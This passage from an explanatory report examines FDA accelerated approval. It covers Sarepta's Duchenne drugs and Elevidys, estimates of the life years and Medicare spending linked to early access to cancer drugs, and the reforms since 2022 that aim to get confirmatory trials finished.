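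Woodcock considered the reviewers' threshold unreasonable. In Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval After Eteplirsen*, she justified flexibility because the disease kills children, has no treatment and affects few people, and because the drug had been relatively safe. In a letter published by UCLA (2016), a group of Duchenne specialists argued that any amount of dystrophin was reasonably likely to help.

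Nobody had good evidence for a precise threshold, so Woodcock had a point about the 10 percent figure. But the Becker comparison did not supply that evidence, because people with Becker usually have much more dystrophin than the boys on eteplirsen did. No drug had shown that raising dystrophin to about 1 percent helped anyone. The specialists' argument would also make irrelevant the size of the effect, which the FDA is supposed to weigh.

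In February 2016, 109 members of Congress urged the FDA to speed up approval of a Duchenne drug, and 52 members of the public spoke at the advisory meeting in April, according to BioSpace's *Victory at Last! Sarepta Stock Doubles as the FDA Finally Approves DMD*. Pink Sheet's *Eteplirsen Review Offers Lessons For FDA, Advocacy Groups, Industry* reports that some FDA reviewers felt patient input had turned into intimidation. Woodcock told the board hearing Unger's appeal that Duchenne drug development could suffer without an approval, according to Pink Sheet's *Woodcock's Consideration of Sarepta Financial Issues Raises Eyebrows*.

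The board found that Woodcock had followed the correct process, but urged Commissioner Robert Califf to review the science himself or convene outside experts. Califf deferred to Woodcock, and the FDA approved eteplirsen on September 19, 2016. Europe's drug regulator refused to approve it two years later.

### The overdue trial

The FDA required Sarepta to run a two-year randomized trial, with completion due in November 2020 and a final report in May 2021. The approval letter in FDA's *Approval Package* (2016) says the trial should compare the approved dose with a much higher one, but it does not require a placebo group.

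This design may not show whether the approved dose works. If boys on the higher dose do better, that would be good evidence that eteplirsen works at that dose, but not that it works at the approved one. If both groups do equally well, either both doses help or neither does. As of February 2026 the trial was still running, according to EMA (2026), the European regulator, more than five years after its original completion date. Exondys 51 has now been on sale for ten years without a result from the trial.

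Eteplirsen's approval also made it harder for the FDA to refuse the next drug. In 2019 the agency rejected Sarepta's Vyondys 53 (golodirsen), which works the same way in boys with different mutations. Unger was concerned about infections and kidney damage and objected to using dystrophin again. Sarepta appealed and won. Peter Stein, the official who granted the appeal, also criticized the company's slow progress on the eteplirsen trial, according to Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*. The FDA approved Amondys 45 (casimersen) in 2021, again because it raised dystrophin.

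### The failed trial of Vyondys and Amondys

Sarepta tested the two later drugs together in a placebo-controlled trial called ESSENCE, which took nine years. It enrolled 228 boys aged 6 to 13 who could still walk, and two thirds received the drug that matched their mutation. NeurologyLive's *FDA Accepts Sarepta's sNDAs for Casimersen and Golodirsen for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy* (2026) gives the results after 96 weeks. The main endpoint was speed in climbing four steps, and the treated boys did better than those on placebo by 0.06 steps per second. If the drugs had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 31 percent of the time. The treated boys also showed no significant benefit in how far they could walk in six minutes or how fast they covered 10 meters.

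Dystrophin rose significantly, by roughly 0.7 percent of the normal amount. The drugs improved the surrogate, as they had before approval, but did not clearly improve what the boys could do.

The trial does not rule out a benefit from the drugs. Its reported p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.06 steps per second worse to 0.18 better. Sarepta has equated a difference of 0.11 with 30 percent slower decline, so a difference of 0.18 would slow the decline by nearly half.

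Sarepta blames the COVID-19 pandemic, when many boys missed doses and stayed indoors. According to Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs despite missed confirmatory trial*, the company reanalyzed the data without the 57 boys, out of 225, whose treatment overlapped with the worst of the pandemic. The difference rose to 0.11 steps per second, with a p-value of 0.09.

For the average to be 0.06 overall and 0.11 among the remaining boys, the 57 excluded boys must have done worse on the drugs than on placebo, by roughly 0.1 steps per second. Missed doses would not fully explain this, because they could erase a benefit but not make the drugs worse than placebo. With only 57 boys, that result could easily be due to chance, but so could the better result among the other boys. Sarepta has since presented an updated analysis that excludes only about 23 boys. The company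 had changed the trial's main endpoint less than a year before it announced the results, although the original endpoint, the six-minute walk, did not show a significant benefit either.

According to BioPharma Dive, Doug Ingram, then Sarepta's chief executive, told analysts that when the FDA approved Vyondys, it told the company it would call for withdrawal only if "no relevant analysis would confirm a clinical benefit." If that is accurate, almost any drug could meet the standard. Suppose a drug does nothing and a company runs 20 independent analyses, each with a 2.5 percent chance of a falsely favorable result. The chance that at least one looks favorable is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 percent. Analyses of the same boys are not independent, which lowers the chance, but a company can also run more than 20.

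Sarepta applied to convert both drugs to traditional approval instead of withdrawing them. The FDA accepted the applications for review in June 2026 and plans to decide by February 28, 2027. If it rejects them, the drugs could leave the market.

The applications rely heavily on comparisons between treated patients and untreated patients from other studies. Sarepta (2026) says these comparisons link Vyondys to a 7.5-year delay in needing a ventilator at night, and its exon-skipping drugs in general to a three- to four-year delay in losing the ability to walk. Such comparisons can cover a longer period than a trial can. But the patients weren't randomized, so better care may explain the treated boys' results. The 7.5-year figure dates from 2024, little more than four years after Vyondys reached the market, so it probably depends on projections of how patients will do.

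### Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy given as a single infusion. It uses a virus to deliver a gene for a shortened form of dystrophin. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in June 2023 for 4- and 5-year-olds who could walk, and it cost $3.2 million per patient, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues.

The confirmatory trial, EMBARK, was already underway and reported four months later. Researchers randomly assigned 125 boys aged 4 to 7 to Elevidys or placebo and scored them on 17 activities, such as standing up and jumping, for up to 34 points in total. Boys this young often still gain skills, and after a year the placebo group had gained 1.9 points and the treated group 2.6. The difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from about 0.5 points worse to 1.7 points better. Treated boys did improve more on some secondary measures, including how quickly they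 got up from the floor.

In June 2024 the FDA nonetheless gave Elevidys traditional approval for patients aged 4 and older who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA center responsible for gene therapies, overruled his reviewers, relying on the secondary endpoints and on evidence that the therapy produced the shortened protein. Those results may reflect a real benefit, but a company that misses its main endpoint can usually find a secondary one that looks better, so researchers name the main endpoint in advance.

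After the wider approval, older and heavier patients received the therapy, at higher total doses of virus. In 2025, two boys who could not walk died of acute liver failure after receiving it. A third patient died in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy that used the same virus. In June, Sarepta stopped treating patients who could not walk. In July, the FDA asked it to halt all shipments. Sarepta refused at first, then agreed, and the full halt lasted about a week.

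The FDA faced pressure from both sides. Vinay Prasad, who had replaced Marks, left the agency within days of the restart after criticism from patient advocates and conservative commentators. He returned less than two weeks later. The therapy's label now carries a prominent warning about liver damage and covers only patients who can walk. Sales fell from $282 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $98.1 million in the same quarter a year later. Sarepta is testing whether sirolimus, an immune-suppressing drug, can make the therapy safe enough to use again in patients who cannot walk, and expects 12-week results in early 2027.

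In January 2026, Sarepta reported that boys in EMBARK had better motor function after three years than untreated boys from other studies. Analysts remained skeptical, according to Clinical Trials Arena (2026). A randomized comparison over three years is no longer possible because the boys on placebo received Elevidys after the first year.

### Why removing a drug costs more than refusing it

A company has to persuade the FDA that its drug works before the drug is approved. If it fails, the agency can reject the application by letter, usually without a public hearing. Once the drug is approved, the FDA has to make the case for removing it, and the company can keep selling it while contesting the removal. This process took 11 months for bevacizumab and 30 months for Makena.

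Withdrawing a drug also takes a treatment away from particular patients, who may credit it with keeping them alive or walking, whereas patients who might have benefited from a drug the FDA refused mostly don't know who they are. In a disease that worsens slowly and unevenly, neither a boy's family nor his doctor can tell whether a good year was due to the drug. The doctor may have recommended it for years and would have to explain why it was withdrawn.

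Investors and employees come to depend on it too. Sarepta (2026) reports that its three exon-skipping drugs brought in $965.6 million in 2025 and, even after the failed trial, $230.6 million in the second quarter of 2026, or about $77 million a month. The FDA plans to make its decision nearly 16 months after the ESSENCE results were announced. The company's shares fell nearly 40 percent after the announcement, even though both drugs were still on sale. These sales also help pay for Sarepta's research on other muscle diseases, so a withdrawal could slow work on drugs that might prove better.

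Each of these losses gives someone a reason to oppose removing a drug, though none makes the drug more effective. They also help explain why the FDA quickly removed Pepaxto, which was no longer being sold, and took less than a year to remove the breast cancer use of bevacizumab, which stayed available for other cancers. The cases also differ in the strength of the evidence and the danger of the drug, so dependence is not the only explanation. Boys with Duchenne had few alternatives, so the FDA could reasonably tolerate more uncertainty for them than for patients with several other treatments.

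### The families' case for keeping access

For a family, wrongly removing an exon-skipping drug is much worse than wrongly keeping one. If the FDA removes a drug that works, their son may lose the ability to walk, or later to lift his hand to his mouth, and no subsequent approval can restore it. He has a pointless infusion every week if the FDA keeps a drug that doesn't work. Serious side effects appear to be uncommon, and no new ones appeared in ESSENCE over 144 weeks.

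Parents can also fairly object to treating a failed trial as proof that a drug doesn't work. The disease is rare, and each drug suits only a fraction of patients, so even a nine-year trial left a wide range of effects possible. A drug that slowed decline by 15 percent would probably have failed the same trial, yet many families would want it. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2026), which parents founded, praised the FDA for considering the additional evidence and for its "appropriate regulatory flexibility."

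These arguments justify more tolerance for uncertainty, but on their own they would justify keeping almost any safe drug for a fatal disease on the market. Families still need some reason to think the drug works. They have less reason to take the risk with Elevidys, which can kill and cannot be stopped once a child has received it.

Some of the evidence offered for early access depends on assuming that the drug has the benefit in question. *Impact of Eteplirsen Treatment Initiation Delays on Loss of Ambulation Incidence* simulates how many more boys would stop walking if treatment began six months to two years late. The researchers assumed a hazard ratio of 0.38, taken from earlier comparisons with untreated patients in other studies. An error in that ratio would make the estimated harm from waiting wrong too.

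If it is right, a randomized trial could have confirmed it fairly easily. A trial with equal groups would have an 80 percent chance of detecting so large an effect once about 34 boys had lost the ability to walk, according to the formula for the number of events. Finding enough patients would have been hard, but ESSENCE, a placebo-controlled trial of two similar drugs, enrolled 228 boys. RAPS (2016) reported that at the advisory meeting in April 2016, it was unclear whether Sarepta would ever run a placebo-controlled trial of eteplirsen if the FDA approved it first. Ten years later, the company's required trial still has no placebo group.

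## Have patients gained more from early access than they lost?

Researchers have tried to add up the effects of accelerated approval in cancer, where patients appear to have gained more life from it than they lost. But most of the gain came from a few drugs, and in the most detailed study more than half of patients took drugs with no proven effect on survival. Those drugs were also expensive. Whether early access was worth it depends partly on what else the money could have bought, and on whether early approval kept researchers from finding out which drugs worked.

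### The pathway's best drugs

Until about 2000, people with chronic myeloid leukemia, a cancer of the blood-forming cells, typically lived three to five years. Imatinib (Gleevec) blocks the faulty protein that drives the disease. The FDA gave it accelerated approval on May 10, 2001, after reviewing it for less than three months (FDA, 2001). *Four Decades of Molecular Innovation in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia* reports that about 83 percent of the newly diagnosed patients in its main randomized trial were alive ten years later. Patients' life expectancy is now close to that of the general population, according to *Prognostic scoring systems in chronic myeloid leukaemia*.

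The FDA converted imatinib's approval for previously treated patients from accelerated to regular in December 2003, 31 months after the first approval. If patients had waited until then for the drug, 30 to 45 percent of them would have died first, assuming a constant death rate and a median survival of three to five years. Only a minority could have joined a trial instead of waiting.

Kaltenboeck and colleagues also credit the pathway with early access to HIV drugs, whose effect on viral load turned out to predict survival well, and to pembrolizumab (Keytruda). Pembrolizumab received its first accelerated approval in September 2014 for advanced melanoma, after tumors shrank in 24 percent of patients. By December 2015 a randomized trial had shown that patients lived longer on it than on the standard immunotherapy, according to *Review of Indications of FDA-Approved Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors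 per NCCN Guidelines*. BioCentury's *Keytruda’s master class in accelerated approval* (2021) counted 34 accelerated approvals for the drug, 18 for different uses and the rest for new dosing.

Merck estimated that patients got the drug about three years sooner (case study by Kester, Zalani and colleagues, 2024, in *The Utilization of the Accelerated Approval Pathway in Oncology*). The gain was probably smaller in melanoma, where the approval based on survival came only 15 months after the first approval. For cancer drugs in general, the FDA gives a median gain of 3.1 years. These figures may overstate the time saved, because a company might have finished the confirmatory trial sooner if approval had depended on the result.

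Nobody could have identified pembrolizumab as a success from its response rate alone, because Pepaxto, a myeloma drug that the FDA later withdrew, had a similar response rate, about 24 percent. If regulators want to approve successful drugs early, they have to accept that some of the drugs they approve will fail.

### How likely a drug must be to work

A simple model shows how many failures are acceptable. Suppose a drug works with probability p. If it works, early access gives each patient an average benefit B. If it doesn't, each patient loses H, through side effects or by missing a better treatment. Early access helps on average when

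pB > (1 − p)H, so p > H / (B + H)

Suppose a drug that works adds 0.5 life years per patient, and one that doesn't work takes away 0.1 (about five weeks). Early approval then gains more life than it loses, on average, if the chance that the drug works is above 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17 percent. A regulator could be wrong four times out of five and still do more good than harm. If the chance is 30 percent, giving the drug early to 1,000 patients would, on average, gain 150 life years and lose 70, for a net gain of 80.

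The actual success rate in cancer seems to be above that threshold. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) examined 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020. Randomized trials had shown longer survival for 27 of them (30 percent) and no survival benefit for 30. For the other 33, the effect on survival was still unknown.

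But the threshold depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If a successful drug adds only two months of life and H stays at 0.1, the drug needs a 37.5 percent chance of working. The threshold also rises when patients would have to give up a good alternative, which is one reason the law limits the pathway to drugs that offer an advantage over existing treatments.

H is not always small, either. The FDA approved Oxbryta for sickle cell disease in 2019 because it raised hemoglobin. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that in later data, patients taking it had more of the painful blood vessel blockages that make the disease dangerous. Pfizer withdrew the drug in 2024. Until then, patients and insurers paid an estimated $93,000 a year for it, after discounts.

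### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that approving a drug early has no effect on when researchers learn whether it works, but early approval can delay the answer by many years. The FDA gave Folotyn, a drug for a rare lymphoma, accelerated approval in 2009, when no confirmatory trial was underway. Doctors began using it as part of standard care, which made it harder to enroll patients in a trial, and the drug changed owners in 2019. The FDA and the new owner have agreed on another trial, which should finish in 2030, 21 years after approval.

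A delay like that can make early approval harmful on average when it would otherwise have been beneficial. Suppose 1,000 patients a year need a drug with the values above and a 30 percent chance of working. If the FDA refuses early approval, a two-year trial shows whether the drug works, and the agency approves it if it does. Early approval gains an average of 80 life years annually, or 160 over the two years.

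Suppose early approval also delays the trial's result. If the drug works, the delay does no harm, because patients already have it. If it doesn't work, patients lose 100 life years for each extra year it stays on sale. There is a 70 percent chance that the drug doesn't work, so the expected loss is 70 life years per year of delay. After about 2.3 years of delay, the expected loss exceeds the 160 life years gained.

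Patients who take one unproven drug may also be unavailable for a trial of another, which matters most for rare diseases. The model leaves out a benefit too. The prospect of earlier sales attracts investment in research, which helps patients if the money goes to drugs that work.

### Life years gained in Medicare

Naci and colleagues tried to measure the gains. They counted the Medicare patients who, through 2020, started a drug after its accelerated approval and before the FDA converted that approval to a regular one or the approved use was withdrawn. Medicare's public data don't show what each patient took a drug for, so the researchers estimated this from a large private insurer's claims. They then used survival results from trials to model how much longer these patients had lived by the end of 2022 than they would have on the comparison treatment.

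They estimated that 178,708 patients gained 76,164 life years, an average of about five months each. Three uses accounted for 68.4 percent of the total:

- nivolumab for melanoma
- pembrolizumab for non-small cell lung cancer, the most common type of lung cancer
- pemetrexed, a chemotherapy drug, given with pembrolizumab and carboplatin for a form of the same cancer

Only 45.3 percent of patients took a drug for a use with a proven survival benefit. Another 48.2 percent took one for a use without a survival benefit, and the effect on survival was unknown for the remaining 6.5 percent. About 17 percent took drugs for uses that were later withdrawn from the market, and that share reached 25.8 percent in 2020.

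The gains and costs varied enormously by type of cancer:

| Cancer | Patients | Life years gained | Average gain per patient | Added Medicare spending | Cost per life year gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 21,695 | 34,965 | 19 months | $0.9 billion | $25,947 |
| Lung cancer | 30,501 | 22,286 | 9 months | $2.0 billion | $91,339 |
| Multiple myeloma | 19,455 | 8,159 | 5 months | $3.1 billion | $383,747 |
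| Breast cancer | 31,245 | 1,648 | 19 days | $7.4 billion | $4.5 million |
| All cancers studied | 178,708 | 76,164 | 5 months | $20.1 billion | $263,371 |

Outside melanoma and lung cancer, the average gain was less than two months. In lymphoma, the modeled effect was a small net loss of life, at a cost of $2.8 billion.

Most breast cancer patients took drugs for uses without a survival benefit, even though three of the six approved uses lengthened survival. Those three spent an average of 16 months under accelerated approval, compared with 36 months for the other three. The study stops counting new patients when a drug converts to regular approval, because from then on they would have had it anyway. A successful drug that converts quickly therefore adds little to the total, while a drug that doesn't lengthen life can add patients and spending for years.

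The estimate could be too low or too high. It leaves out any gains after the end of 2022, when many patients were still alive. This probably matters most for immunotherapies that keep some patients alive for a decade. The researchers also left out quality of life, though they cite evidence that fewer than 5 percent of cancer drugs approved from 2000 to 2020 improved it.

Other choices made the pathway look better. Naci and colleagues counted favorable survival results even when these could have been due to chance. When they could not tell which of several similar uses a patient had received a drug for, they assigned the patient to the use with the largest benefit. If a drug had no survival data, they assumed it did not affect survival, so they could have missed deaths from side effects.

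### Spending and prices

Medicare spent $20.1 billion more on these drugs than the comparison treatments would have cost. Of that, $11.9 billion went to uses with no survival benefit. The overall cost of $263,371 per life year is well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that US analysts commonly consider reasonable for a year of life in good health. If other care could have added a life year for $150,000, the same money would have added 134,000 life years, compared with the 76,164 that patients gained.

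That comparison assumes Medicare would have spent the savings on other care, which it might not have. It also depends on prices, which companies set. Added spending averaged about $112,000 per patient. At $150,000 per life year, a drug would have to add nine months of life to justify that spending, so even a drug certain to add six months would not meet that threshold. At half the price, patients would have gained just as much, and the whole group of drugs would have cost about $132,000 per life year, which is within the usual range.

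Slow confirmation also raised the cost. It fell to $178,728 per life year when the researchers counted only the first 17 months of early access, the median length of a confirmatory trial. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite the Inspector General's estimate that Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs whose confirmatory trials were behind schedule.

Companies can charge full price before they have shown a benefit, and Naci and colleagues cite research finding that prices don't rise when a trial later shows longer survival. One insurer, Independence Blue Cross, responded by refusing to cover drugs for the first 18 months after accelerated approval. The policy avoids paying for ineffective drugs but also denies patients effective ones. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that such blanket restrictions are uncommon.

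### The estimate of 263,000 life years

Defenders of the pathway usually cite a larger estimate from a 2024 study led by Ágnes Benedict of Evidera, a research consultancy. The study estimated that accelerated approval gave about 911,000 US cancer patients 263,000 extra life years between 2006 and 2022. The drug company Johnson & Johnson paid for the study, according to its own *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology*. The American Cancer Society and the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute helped fund the Medicare study. Naci has separately received consulting fees from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supports efforts to lower drug prices.

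The two studies used a similar method. According to Johnson & Johnson's *Cancer patients need more time. Accelerated approval helps give them that*, the Benedict study also counted gains between accelerated and full approval, and it included drugs that later left the market.

| | Medicare study | Study funded by Johnson & Johnson |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Approvals from 2012 to 2020 | 2006 to 2022 |
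| Patients | 178,708, in Medicare | About 911,000, all US patients |
| Drug uses included | 90 | 69, all with survival data |
| Life years gained | 76,164 | 263,000 (148,000 to 368,000 in other scenarios) |
| Average gain per patient | 5.1 months | 3.5 months |

The study with the larger total found a smaller gain per patient: 4.8 months in its most favorable scenario, which is less than the Medicare study's average. Its total is larger because it counted five times as many people. Medicare patients receive a little over half of US cancer diagnoses. Including everyone else would therefore roughly double the Medicare study's count, and covering a period almost twice as long would account for much of the remaining difference.

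Naci and colleagues object that Benedict's team left out 47 percent of eligible uses, took patient numbers from a private database without giving details, and relied partly on nonrandomized studies. BioCentury's *Quantifying impact of accelerated approval on life extension* (2024) called the 263,000 figure "far from firm" but almost certainly too low. Including the omitted uses could raise or lower the total, because a drug without survival data may lengthen or shorten lives.

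Estimates for breast cancer conflict much more sharply. *Clinical Benefits of the Accelerated Approval Program in Oncology* credits the pathway with nearly 160,000 life years for 233,305 breast cancer patients, or about eight months each, compared with 19 days in the Medicare study. The first study covered ten breast cancer therapies, and the Medicare study covered six approved uses. Even the estimates favorable to the pathway don't fit together well, since the 160,000 figure is more than half of Benedict's total for all cancers.

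### Whether the FDA is too strict or too lax

People who think the FDA is too strict emphasize the patients who die waiting for a drug to be approved. *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* (2018) calculates how many years of life patients could have gained if certain cancer drugs had been approved a year sooner. Erlotinib, for example, added a median of about two months of life in lung cancer. If all 152,794 eligible patients a year in North America had taken it, approval one year sooner would have given them a total of about 26,000 more years of life. But the drugs on the list had already been shown to lengthen life. A regulator who approved drugs a year sooner would also approve some that don't, and the calculation leaves out the harm those would do to patients.

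Critics who think the FDA is too lax point to how many drugs fail to show a benefit. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* found that in 19 of the 46 older cancer approvals, the drug had not improved survival or quality of life in confirmatory trials, and that results for another seven were not yet available. The insurers whom Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed also often felt that the FDA had become too lenient and too open to industry influence.

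*The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* (2024), a commentary from the National Pharmaceutical Council, a research group that drug companies fund, objects that this kind of count gives equal weight to a drug that thousands of people take and one that hardly anyone uses. It also argues that a drug that fails to beat the standard treatment may still work about as well, and that companies often run the confirmatory trial in patients with less advanced disease, where a survival gain is harder to detect.

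The first objection is right. In the Medicare study, only 30 percent of the approved uses had a proven survival benefit, but 45 percent of patients took a drug for one of those uses. Counting patients instead of approved uses makes the pathway look better, though more than half of patients still took a drug for a use without a proven survival benefit. The second objection is weaker because the pathway requires an advantage over existing treatments. A drug that only matches the standard treatment may be worth having if it is easier to tolerate or helps patients who can't take the standard one, but paying much more for it is hard to justify.

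Some people with advanced cancer would rather take a drug with uncertain benefit than wait. But Naci and colleagues cite a survey experiment in which many patients strongly preferred to know that a drug would lengthen their lives, and some would wait longer to find out. Early access lets patients choose for themselves only if their doctors tell them that the benefit is unproven. Kaltenboeck and colleagues found that doctors often don't tell them, or don't know it themselves.

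Few people on either side want to abolish the pathway. Ian Liu, who led the critical study of cancer approvals, told RAPS that giving patients with unmet needs access to drugs is a good thing, and the National Pharmaceutical Council wants companies to finish their confirmatory trials on time. They mostly disagree about the weaker approvals. If the FDA had refused all six breast cancer uses, Medicare patients would have lost 1,648 life years and the program would have saved $7.4 billion. But the agency couldn't have known this when it made its decisions, and a stricter standard might also have kept out pembrolizumab, which had a 24 percent response rate. Faster confirmatory trials would have limited the losses from drugs that failed without delaying access to the ones that worked.

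## Have reforms since 2022 strengthened outcome verification?

In December 2022, after the aducanumab investigation and the Inspector General's report on late trials, Congress gave the FDA stronger powers to get confirmatory trials finished. Those powers have probably reduced delays, but most drugs approved under them are too new for us to confirm this. FDA officials have since proposed accepting less evidence for many drugs, but they have also rejected some applications because a surrogate was not enough.

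### The 2022 act

Before the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, a company could receive accelerated approval without having started its confirmatory trial. More than a year after approval, some companies had no final trial plan or had not enrolled a single patient, according to Crowell & Moring's *Draft Guidance From FDA Explains When an Accelerated Approval Trial Is “Underway”*, a law firm's summary. The act gives the FDA explicit authority to require that the trial be underway before approval or within a set time afterward. The agency had already begun to require this of some companies, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process*. The act leaves the decision to the FDA, which "may require, as appropriate," an early start.

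Companies must now report on their trials about every 180 days instead of once a year. These reports are useful mainly because the FDA can also set enrollment targets and other milestones. If a company has agreed to enroll 300 patients in 30 months and has enrolled only 15 after six months, the agency can see that enrollment is on course to take ten years. It no longer has to wait for the final deadline to act. Missing the targets can be grounds for withdrawing the drug by a faster procedure, as Al-Faruque explains in *Accelerated approval* (2025).

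That faster procedure could let the FDA skip a second meeting of its outside advisers, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approval Reforms Give US FDA More Power And Flexibility*. With Makena, the advisers voted for withdrawal in 2019, but the agency still held a hearing three years later. Citeline adds that Congress did not grant some other powers the FDA had asked for.

The act also created a council to keep the FDA's use of accelerated approval consistent. Its members include the heads of the agency's drug, biologics and cancer centers, according to the statute's text on CounselStack, a legal database. The council advises review teams and must publish a report every year.

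These provisions don't change what counts as confirmation, so the FDA can still convert an accelerated approval to a traditional one because the drug did well on another surrogate. The act also covers only accelerated approvals, and the July 2026 JAMA study found that many cancer drugs receive traditional approval based on surrogates.

### What counts as "underway"

The FDA proposed a definition in January 2025. It generally intends to consider a trial underway if it meets three conditions:

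- The target completion date is consistent with prompt work, given the trial's design.
- The company's progress and plans give enough assurance that it will finish on time.
- Enrollment has begun.

A company could meet the last condition by enrolling one patient, so the other two matter more. They require judgment, and the FDA can make exceptions if a company justifies them. Richard Pazdur, then head of the agency's cancer center, was stricter. Citeline's *US FDA Writing Guidance On What ‘Ongoing’ Means For Confirmatory Trials* reports that he said he would not grant accelerated approval without a confirmatory trial underway, even for a drug that looked safe and effective.

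The definition was still a draft in May 2026. Gibson Dunn's *FDA to require confirmatory trials be underway prior to accelerated approval* (2025), another law firm's summary, says that the FDA usually follows its drafts but that the new administration might not keep this one.

The requirement is hardest on small companies that need sales to pay for research. Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe Forzinity, a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that weakens the heart and affects fewer than 150 living Americans. Its maker, Stealth BioTherapeutics, first applied in 2021, with a trial whose randomized part had found no benefit. The FDA refused to review that application. It later rejected a second one but suggested that the company try knee strength as a surrogate. Stealth then laid off 30 percent of its staff. It planned to pay for the confirmatory trial by selling a voucher for faster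 FDA review, which it would receive only if the drug was approved.

The FDA granted accelerated approval in September 2025 and gave the company until early 2026 to begin enrolling patients. The exception was reasonable for such a rare disease, but the companies with the least money to start a trial early may also have the most trouble finishing it.

### One trial for both approvals

In 2023 the FDA's cancer center said it preferred randomized trials to single-arm trials, though it still allowed single-arm trials in some circumstances. It also described how a company could use one randomized trial for both accelerated and regular approval, by comparing the groups on a surrogate early and on survival later.

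Suppose a company enrolls 600 patients over two years and gives half of them a new drug and half the standard treatment. The standard treatment shrinks tumors in 25 percent of patients, and the company expects the new drug to do so in 45 percent. Researchers need only about 170 patients for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, so they can compare response rates after 13 months, when the first 170 have each had six months of follow-up. If the drug also lowers the death rate by a quarter, they need about 380 deaths to detect that reduction. If median survival on the standard treatment is 18 months, the trial will reach that number after about 43 months.

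If the FDA grants accelerated approval in month 20, the company will already have enrolled 500 of its 600 patients. It will have only 100 left to recruit when recruiting becomes harder because patients can get the drug from their own doctors. The survival result arrives about two years after approval and comes from the kind of patients the drug was approved for, not patients at an earlier stage of the disease.

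A randomized trial that measures both response and survival also helps researchers test the surrogate itself. It adds a data point to the trial-level association between drugs' effects on response and their effects on survival. A single-arm trial can't contribute to that association because it gives no estimate of the drug's effect on survival.

Patients in the control group may still leave to take the drug once it is on the market. George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, urged companies in October 2025 to avoid this crossover in confirmatory trials, according to BioCentury's *CDER Director George Tidmarsh’s biomarker comments, in his own words* (2025). Avoiding crossover would give a clearer survival result, but some control patients would have to go without a drug that other people could already buy.

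### Evidence that the changes work

The FDA is withdrawing more failed accelerated approvals for cancer drugs. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawals between 1999 and 2021, and 25 since. But the increase began before Congress passed the 2022 reforms. The FDA's cancer center had started its own review of overdue and failed approvals in 2021, and that review probably explains much of the increase.

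The FDA has used the faster withdrawal procedure in one contested case, Pepaxto, which took seven months. Pepaxto's maker had already stopped selling the drug in the United States, so the procedure is still untested against a company with large sales to protect.

There is better reason to expect results from the rule on starting confirmatory trials early. Among cancer drugs approved before the act, those with a confirmatory trial already underway at approval converted to full approval about two to three years sooner than the others, though part of that gap arose because companies start sooner when they trust their drug. In 15 interviews with Kaltenboeck and colleagues, both insurers and drug companies said they liked the requirement, and the companies said it helped with enrollment, but these are opinions rather than measurements.

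A proper test would compare how many confirmatory trials finish on time for drugs approved before and after the act, but it is too early for that. Even with a trial underway, cancer drugs have typically taken about three years to convert to regular approval, so companies are only now due to report on many of the 2023 approvals.

### One pivotal trial as the default

In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced that one pivotal trial would become the norm. Roughly half of the drugs approved in 2025 already had only one late-stage trial, but the announcement still mattered for common diseases. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) explains that companies previously had to persuade reviewers that one trial was enough, whereas reviewers would now have to justify asking for two.

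A second trial mainly protects against approving a drug that looked effective by chance. Suppose that 30 of every 100 drugs entering pivotal trials work, that a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, and that a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of looking effective. If the FDA required one successful trial, it would approve 24 drugs that work and about two that don't, so about 7 percent of approved drugs would be useless. If it required two, that share would fall to about 0.2 percent, but only 19 of the working drugs would be approved. When the FDA accepts a single trial, the law still requires other supporting evidence, which should screen out some of the useless drugs.

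The change has less effect on the reliability of surrogates, since a second trial that measures the same surrogate cannot test whether the surrogate predicts a benefit. Prasad and Makary listed a surrogate outcome among the reasons the FDA might ask for two trials, but the second trial will help verify benefit only if it measures a clinical endpoint.

### Individualized therapies and rare diseases

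In the same month, the FDA proposed a "plausible mechanism" framework for treatments, chiefly gene editing and drugs that act on RNA, aimed at genetic diseases too rare for an ordinary trial. The framework describes how a company can meet the existing legal standard with a small study that compares treated patients with records of how the disease usually progresses.

Under the draft, the company identifies the genetic or molecular defect that causes the disease and designs a therapy to act on that defect or its immediate effects. It needs good records of untreated patients, and it must then confirm that the therapy reached its target and show that patients improved. HHS says a biomarker can substitute for clinical improvement for traditional approval if it is an established predictor of benefit.

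These conditions avoid some of the usual problems with surrogates. The company has to treat a known cause of the disease, whereas the extra heartbeats in CAST may have been only a sign of heart damage. If a child with a disease that always gets worse begins to recover after treatment, the therapy is a likely reason even without a control group. This kind of evidence is much weaker when the disease varies from child to child, because a few patients who would have done well anyway can make a treatment look effective.

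The framework relies most on mechanism when a company adds versions of a gene-editing therapy for other mutations in the same gene, because the FDA may accept them without tests in patients who have those mutations. That may be the only practical way to treat a mutation found in three people, but an edit that works at one site in a gene may fail or cause damage at another. The draft anticipates follow-up after approval, though Arnold & Porter note that it gives few details of how companies would collect safety data. The draft could also apply to other kinds of therapy, including some for common diseases. Relying on mechanism would be much harder to defend there, because companies could run larger trials.

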